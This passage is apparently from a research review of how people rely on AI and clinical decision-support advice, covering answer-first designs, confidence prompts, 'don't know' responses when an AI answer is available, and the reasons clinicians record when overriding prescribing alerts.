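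Surprisingly, these people followed the AI's mistakes more often than the others did when its suggestion appeared immediately. The others were more likely to choose a different wrong ingredient (38% compared with 16%), so someone who doesn't follow a wrong suggestion hasn't necessarily checked it.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest. These reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

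### Answering first in a face-matching task

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) test answering first more directly in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's advice next to the photographs, and 40 by answering first. When they answered first, they saw the advice only if the AI disagreed, and they could then change their answer.

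People did better with either kind of advice than without any, but the two kinds did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. We can calculate the number of mistakes per 1,000 decisions from the published percentages:

| Mistake | Advice next to the photographs | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
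| Total | 77 | 68 |

Answering first made people better at resisting wrong advice when they saw it. But on the pairs that the AI got wrong, 26% of people's first answers were also wrong, so the tool had no disagreement to show them. When these answers are included, people who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer slightly more often than people who saw the advice immediately. These figures are imprecise because the AI was wrong about only three pairs in each set of 40.

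Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying AI advice until people have given their own answer can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. This conclusion applies to the advice people saw, which they got only on pairs where their first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right in these cases, people kept their own answer 41% of the time. As a share of all decisions, however, people rejected correct advice less often when they answered first.

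About 88% of the first answers were right, when guessing would have produced 50%, so they weren't perfunctory. However, the researchers had promised a bonus to the best performers, and pressing a key for "match" takes little more effort than pressing one at random.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. With 30 minutes, people who started without a chatbot wrote better essays than people who had one from the beginning. With 10 minutes, people who had one from the beginning wrote better essays. A designer who requires users to answer first should therefore check whether they have enough time.

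### What a confidence prompt can change

Suppose an accountant accepts an AI tool's decision to treat a dinner as a business expense, and the tool then asks how sure they are, from 1 to 5. The accountant may already have doubts and enter a 2, in which case the question only records their confidence. The question could also change their confidence, by making them notice a doubt or feel surer than before. Or the accountant might open the receipt, see that the dinner was a birthday party, and change the decision.

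Only the changed decision prevents the mistake immediately, although a supervisor could use the confidence rating of 2 to pick out the expense for a second check. Researchers can test whether the prompt changes decisions by comparing users who get it with a group that doesn't. It is harder to test whether the prompt changes how sure people feel, because asking the comparison group about this would give them the prompt too.

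People don't seem to choose their confidence ratings at random. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had given the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% when they had given the highest. The analysis was exploratory, however, and covered only 27 people.

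### Whether rating confidence affects performance

Psychologists have tested confidence prompts on tasks without AI, with conflicting results. The timing of the prompt may matter. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) briefly showed students two squares and asked which one contained more dots. Sometimes the students chose between "left" and "right". At other times they also had to show their confidence by choosing "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" or "definitely right".

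In the first experiment, adding confidence to the choice lowered accuracy from 78% to 75% and made students about a third slower. The second experiment also had students rate their confidence after choosing:

| When students rated their confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 79.2% |
| While choosing | 71.3% |
| After choosing | 79.8% |

Rating confidence afterwards neither helped nor did harm. Choosing among four buttons may be harder than choosing between two, although Double and Birney think this explanation is unlikely. Reviewing an AI suggestion takes longer than comparing dots, so a user would have more time to act on a doubt.

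Wording may matter too. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) gave people 12 pattern puzzles. One group rated how confident they were in each answer. A second rated how confident they were that two colored squares matched, and a third rated the squares without seeing the word "confident". However, the groups' average scores were almost the same (7.1, 7.2 and 6.9 out of 12).

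But people who had expected to do well did better when their rating question contained the word "confident", even when it was about the squares. Double and Birney suggest that the word reminds people of how capable they feel. In a second experiment, people who had expected to do badly did worse when they rated their confidence than when they rated the squares.

Asking "How likely is it that you answered correctly?" had no clear effect on anyone's score, so it may be a safer wording. But its effect was not significantly different from that of the "confident" wording, and the "likely" ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When a person gave a right answer and a wrong answer different ratings, the right answer had the higher rating about 84% of the time with "confident" and 72% with "likely".

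In an earlier experiment, Double and Birney found that people who rated their confidence solved more pattern puzzles than people who didn't. A three-year study of schoolchildren, *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*, found no effect. A designer would therefore have to test in the tool whether a confidence prompt makes people think harder.

### Teaching people how sure to be

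If users' confidence matched their accuracy, they might know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?* with a task in which people predicted someone's income from a short profile.

In the first experiment, 241 people made predictions without AI. One group had to give reasons why their prediction might be wrong, another bet coins on each prediction, and a third got feedback on 20 practice predictions. All three groups made more accurate predictions than a control group. Giving reasons and getting feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People found giving reasons the most mentally demanding.

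The researchers then tested feedback with 117 people. Each person made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and made a final decision. People who had received feedback were less likely to reject correct advice, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as the others. They also more often chose the more confident prediction, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but led to more mistakes when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

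People's final predictions were more accurate with feedback, but so were their first ones, made before they saw any advice. Practice with known answers may have made them better at the task itself. When people initially disagreed with the AI, feedback made no significant difference to how often their final predictions were right. The study also can't show what a confidence prompt does, because both groups had one.

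Newer work suggests that AI can change users' confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence moved toward the level the AI displayed. This reduced overconfidence among people who had been surer than the AI, but increased it among overconfident people who had been less sure than the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice raised people's confidence both in themselves and in the AI. A confidence rating collected after a tool shows its advice may therefore partly reflect that advice.

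### Repeated and midpoint ratings

Satisficing theory predicts that users will keep entering the same confidence rating or choose the midpoint. We know of no study that has counted how often users of AI tools do either, although one may exist.

The usual measures of calibration can hide the problem. Ma and colleagues used expected calibration error, which groups decisions by the confidence people entered, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. Two hypothetical users each review 20 suggestions and make 15 correct decisions:

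| User | Confidence entered | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% on all 20 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 points |
| Second | 95% on ten | 10 of 10 (100%) | 5 points |
| | 60% on the other ten | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 points |

The first user's error is zero, a perfect score, and the second user's is 7.5 points. But only the second user's ratings help in deciding which suggestions to check again, because they put all five mistakes in one group of ten. The comparison of right and wrong answers in Double and Birney's puzzle study ignores ties, so it produces no result for someone who gives every answer the same rating.

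Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing data. For example, people in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after seeing AI advice. Researchers could check how often each person repeated a rating and whether they did so more in later decisions. They would also need a mix of easy and hard decisions, because a repeated rating can be honest when the decisions are similarly hard. Kokje and colleagues were already concerned about monotony, which is partly why they asked for confidence only after disagreements.

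### When an AI answer is available, few people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. A random group could also get an answer from an AI, which the researchers had chosen because it was almost always wrong on these questions. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as "don't know" answers. These are the results when people had no money at stake:

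| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with a confidence rating after each question | 17% | 1% |
| Same, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

Access to the AI also made people less accurate and much more confident. Across the last three experiments, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

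The confidence prompt may also have changed people's answers. Without AI, "don't know" answers were about half as common in the experiment with confidence ratings as in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the ratings encouraged people to guess. Perhaps people no longer needed to say "don't know" because they could express doubt with a low rating. But these were separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

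In the last three experiments, some people also stood to gain 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one. When they were reminded of this before every question, "don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without. At the reported rates, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

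### Whether the AI's answer is the new easy way out

Survey respondents can say "don't know" to avoid the work of forming an opinion, and AI users could use the AI's answer in the same way. The answer looks acceptable, and users who get something wrong can blame the AI. This fits Krosnick's description of strong satisficers, who look for an answer that is easy to choose and defend. People also asked the AI for help on fewer of the six questions when money was at stake (4.5 instead of 5.3), as we would expect if motivation matters.

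However, leaving a box blank is less work than asking an AI, reading its reply and typing an answer. If people only wanted to save effort, many would probably have kept leaving it blank. Their high confidence suggests that they believed the AI, and someone who gets an answer from a source they trust no longer has a reason to say "don't know". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment in which people with more trust in technology were more likely to follow faulty advice.

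Trusting the AI would also be sensible if it were usually right, and people in these experiments had no way of knowing that it was almost never right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that "don't know" answers might not decrease as much with a more reliable AI.

People do seem to fall back on the AI's answer now instead of "don't know", but trust in the AI explains this at least as well as low effort. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of users that the AI is often wrong about this kind of question. If those users still copied its answers, and did so more often on later questions, low effort would be the better explanation.

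Survey experiments suggest that people will press a "not sure" button if a tool offers one, but that few will press it once they can see an AI answer. A designer who wants to know when users are unsure should therefore offer the button before the AI's answer appears.

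## Reasons recorded in working decision-support systems

Hospital prescribing software shows what happens when people have to give reasons every working day for years. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results, and displays an alert about any possible problem. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Many systems prompt the doctor for a reason for the override, which the doctor chooses from a menu or types into a box.

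Most of these systems use fixed rules, such as warning about any patient who takes two particular drugs together, rather than machine learning. Much of the evidence comes from alerts shown between 2009 and 2019.

The records show what clinicians chose or typed in millions of real decisions, but not what they were thinking or would have decided without the prompt.

### Ten sites and 177 reasons

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of drug interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organizations. Clinicians overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts they saw in 2016. The organizations' menus of override reasons contained 177 different reasons in total. Two organizations offered only three, while another offered 100.

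Seven sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant", usually because they used one menu for every type of alert. Clinicians chose an irrelevant reason about 85,000 times, or in 4% of the overrides with a recorded reason. At least 70,000 of these choices must have come from sites with 21 options or fewer, because the site with the 100-option menu recorded fewer than 15,000 reasons altogether.

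The true share of careless choices is probably higher than 4%, since a clinician who clicks "will monitor" without reading the alert looks the same in the records as one who means it. But not every "irrelevant" reason was careless. The researchers put "Will cancel the NSAID" in this category, though canceling a painkiller could be a sensible response to an interaction.

Three types of reason accounted for 78% of the total: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. These reasons would fit almost any alert, as satisficing theory predicts of stock reasons, but a careful clinician would often give them too.

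Two of the ten sites required a reason for every override. We can calculate how they compared with the others:

| | Reason required (2 sites) | Reason optional (8 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 93% | 90% |
| Overrides with a recorded reason | 100% | 37% |

There is no sign that sites requiring a reason had fewer overrides, though we would expect fewer if clinicians wanted to avoid giving reasons. Perhaps this is because choosing a reason from a menu takes a second or two, while following the alert means rethinking the treatment. The comparison can't settle whether requiring a reason changes decisions, because the sites chose their own policies and showed different alerts, and a single site produced 87% of the alerts in the "required" column.

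### What menus leave out

*Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (2010) compares two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions. One had a menu of reasons for overriding alerts, and the other had a text box. Over a year, doctors had to acknowledge 15,636 alerts of types that both systems issued. The reasons from the menu matched those from the text box only 46% of the time.

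Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that weren't on the menu. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. In this natural experiment, the researchers didn't assign doctors to a system, so differences between the doctors or their patients could explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a hospital that looked only at its menu records could easily have missed how many doctors thought the alerts were wrong.

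Doctors expressed "will monitor as recommended" in 209 ways, which makes free-text answers hard to count. Wright and colleagues left free text out of their study because it often contains confidential patient information and sometimes passwords. Some sites also agreed to share only anonymous totals.

How easily people can find the text box affects how often they use it. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes antibiotic software at two Swiss hospital systems. In the first, doctors who wanted to type their own reason for prescribing an antibiotic had to enter "Other" before a box appeared, and very few did. In the second, typing was easier and much more common, but doctors often typed a reason that was already on the menu. Doctors in the first system typed considerably more when giving reasons for departing from the software's recommendations, where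 the menu showed "other" in plain view.

Some menus of override reasons include options that don't explain the clinician's decision. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Doctors had to choose from a menu, but 38% of overrides were recorded as "No Overridden Reason Selected" and another 43% as "Physician Approved Override", leaving 81% unexplained.

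After using the menu, doctors could also type a reason. They did so in less than 1% of overrides, and 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". This shows that people with years of training will sometimes fill a box with meaningless letters, as some students did in the forced-answering experiments. Because so few overrides had a typed entry, the figures don't show that most doctors would type nonsense if they had to write something.

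The Saudi doctors' decisions seem to have been much better than their explanations. Two reviewers examined 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. The 79% figure isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million, because the researchers sampled similar numbers of most types of alert. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts but 12% of the sample.

### Checking reasons against patients' charts

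Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether clinicians did what they promised in their override reasons. They reviewed 496 overrides from primary care practices in the Boston area between 2009 and 2011, eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The researchers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

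The researchers then looked for evidence that the stated reasons were true:

| Stated reason | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 36% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 81% |

Clinicians chose "Will monitor as recommended" most often, but it was the least reliable reason. It was also first in the researchers' list of the menu options, so some clinicians may have chosen it because of its position. No one varied the menu order to check. Clinicians who chose this reason and didn't order the test might have forgotten, changed their minds, or never intended to order it.

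Experienced doctors were less likely to do what they had said they would. We calculate from the published percentages that staff physicians did so in about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75% for other clinicians. Under satisficing theory, we would expect people with more ability to give better answers. Perhaps the staff physicians were confident that the patient didn't need the test, in which case their decision was reasonable but their stated reason was false.

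Clinicians can also make a sound decision and leave the reason blank. Those who chose "other" were supposed to explain it, but in 80 of 98 cases they didn't. The researchers found a possible reason in the chart for 70 of those 80, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. They couldn't tell whether the clinician had that reason in mind at the time.

Wright and colleagues recommend letting clinicians order the test from within the alert, so that they can act on "will monitor" immediately. An AI tool could do the same by opening the source when a user chooses "will check the source".

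Some newer menus still encourage clinicians to promise later action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 89% of these overrides they said they would do something later, such as repeat the measurement or review the chart. The only other reason on the menu was "other", so the high percentage may reflect the menu more than the clinicians' actual reasons.

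Even a reason that people rarely use can be unreliable. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) reports that clinicians in an American hospital's intensive care units gave "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for only 1% of 26,501 overrides. The clinicians who used it most also used many other reasons, so they don't seem to have chosen it out of habit. Reviewers examined 93 of these overrides and agreed with 40 of the 48 about allergies, but with none of the 15 about drug interactions. They applied a strict standard to interactions, though, judging an override inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient even in rare cases.

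Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%, but the 0% comes from those same 15 overrides. An average would mean little because the studies differed so much in their alerts and standards. The review does show that a high override rate doesn't prove careless prescribing.

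### When there are too many alerts

Clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore even the important ones. This is called alert fatigue. In the Saudi hospitals, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug doctors ordered for inpatients. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs.

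*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) followed doctors at one hospital for 18 months. Override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts, and more among trainees than among senior staff. This fits the prediction that people take less care as prompts accumulate. But doctors may learn from experience which alerts are usually wrong, and ignoring those is efficient. Doctors who receive many alerts may also have more complicated patients.

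Alert fatigue, unlike ordinary tiredness, may not go away after a break, because a doctor who has learned that alerts are rarely useful will still think so afterward. If users of an AI tool have learned that its warnings are usually wrong, shortening the box where they enter their reasons won't make them take the warnings more seriously.

The number of alerts that appear together also seems to matter. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied alerts that encouraged doctors at a New York health system to reduce diabetes treatment for some older patients. A randomized trial had found that the alerts and related tools made no significant difference to whether treatment followed the guidelines. The odds that a clinician would act on the diabetes alert were 32% lower when several alerts appeared during the same visit. This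 comparison wasn't randomized, and visits with several alerts may differ in other ways.

Clinicians could also comment on the diabetes alerts, but they did so on only 764 of 66,634. In 308 of these comments, clinicians disagreed with the guidelines, and in 203 they said the alert didn't fit their work, for example because another doctor was responsible for the treatment. People who write optional comments are probably more annoyed than most, so these figures don't represent clinicians in general. But the comments gave the researchers possible reasons why the alerts had failed.

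Complaints can be useful even when they come from a small minority. *Cranky comments* (2019) reports that override comments revealed malfunctions in 26% of the active alert rules in one system. A company could learn from angry entries in its AI tool's reason box, whether or not the box improves decisions.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

The best evidence that a reason box can change decisions at work is a trial that made the reasons visible to others. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different combinations of three measures, or to none. One was a prompt for clinicians to justify prescribing an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. Their answer appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box blank, a note that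 they had given no justification appeared instead.

These are the rates of antibiotic prescribing at visits where guidelines advised against it:

| | Start of the trial | After 18 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18 points |
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11 points |

The justification prompt therefore accounted for about 7 percentage points of the drop in inappropriate prescribing. A researcher who had only the records from practices with the prompt might have credited it with all 18. Inappropriate prescribing may have fallen in the other practices because all the clinicians received training on the guidelines and knew researchers were watching.

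A smaller trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), found no such advantage. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 8.0 points among clinicians who had to write justifications and by 8.6 points among those with no intervention. But the first group had only three clinicians and the second only four, so this is weak evidence against the larger trial.

People may think more carefully about decisions they expect to explain to others. The justification prompt could also have worked through follow-up avoidance, since clinicians could avoid writing a justification by not prescribing an antibiotic. To separate these explanations, researchers could make the justification visible to colleagues for some clinicians and private for others. If both groups prescribed equally few antibiotics, the effort of writing or a moment's reflection would be a better explanation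 than concern about what colleagues might think.

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examines what clinicians write in such boxes. In 2019, three pilot projects in Chicago asked primary care clinicians to justify decisions such as prescribing opioids or ordering tests that older patients probably didn't need. As in the antibiotic trial, other clinicians could see the answers, and leaving the box blank produced a note that no justification was given.

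Clinicians still left the justification box blank about a third of the time. They justified 76% of the opioid prescriptions that triggered the alert but only 21% of the tests that did. The 560 justifications averaged 29 characters, or a few words. The most common generic reason was a version of "benefits outweigh risk", and some clinicians wrote only "discussed".

Three physicians rated 65% of the justifications as of "uncertain clinical appropriateness". They saw only the justifications and not the rest of the patient's record, so the rating doesn't mean that 65% of the decisions were doubtful. An auditor couldn't judge a prescription from the word "anxiety" alone, though a colleague who already knows the patient may understand it.

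Some of the longer answers were informative. One clinician ordered a prostate cancer test for a man with bone pain, an earlier abnormal result and a history of refusing further examination. The software required a justification partly because it lacked some relevant facts. In the testing project, clinicians could have avoided the alert by entering a relevant diagnosis in the patient's record beforehand, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may learn to do this. Avoiding the follow-up question would then improve the records, as long as the diagnoses were true.

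The Chicago study didn't measure whether writing justifications changed prescribing. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial worked in different practices and treated a different problem, so they may have written better reasons. We therefore can't conclude that reasons this short improved decisions. But together the two studies make it plausible that a visible reason box could reduce bad decisions while producing a rather poor audit trail, much like the box in Tao and colleagues' classroom experiment.

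### Rejecting machine-learning advice

Machine-learning alerts could reduce alert fatigue by appearing less often. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes MedGuard, which checks for mismatches between a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions. It produced alerts for 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of those alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode at least 46% of alerts and often more than 90%.

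This comparison may overstate how well the new system works. Doctors could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis, which let them keep the prescription. Even if the prescription were wrong, this would be much less work than choosing another drug. Acceptance rates also don't show why doctors rejected the other 43% of alerts.

*Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial that should provide some of these missing reasons. It will test a machine-learning alert that warns primary care clinicians about patients at risk of an opioid overdose. The researchers plan to analyze the comments clinicians write when they override the alert, and to compare how clinicians respond to this alert and to an older one. The trial has no control group, so it can't show whether asking for comments changes what clinicians do.

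Outside medicine, the UK Home Office uses software to recommend which immigration cases officials should consider next and what action they might take. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In its August 2025 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

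The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that the tool follows business rules and "is not trained". It also said that staff make the decision and have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. The tool is therefore closer to a hospital's drug alerts than to a machine-learning model, but an official who wants to avoid writing has the same incentive with either kind of system.

In the hospital records, clinicians overrode about nine in ten alerts even where they had to give a reason, so people don't always avoid the choice that requires one. But overriding an alert lets a doctor go ahead with their own plan, and an official who accepts a recommendation may not have one.
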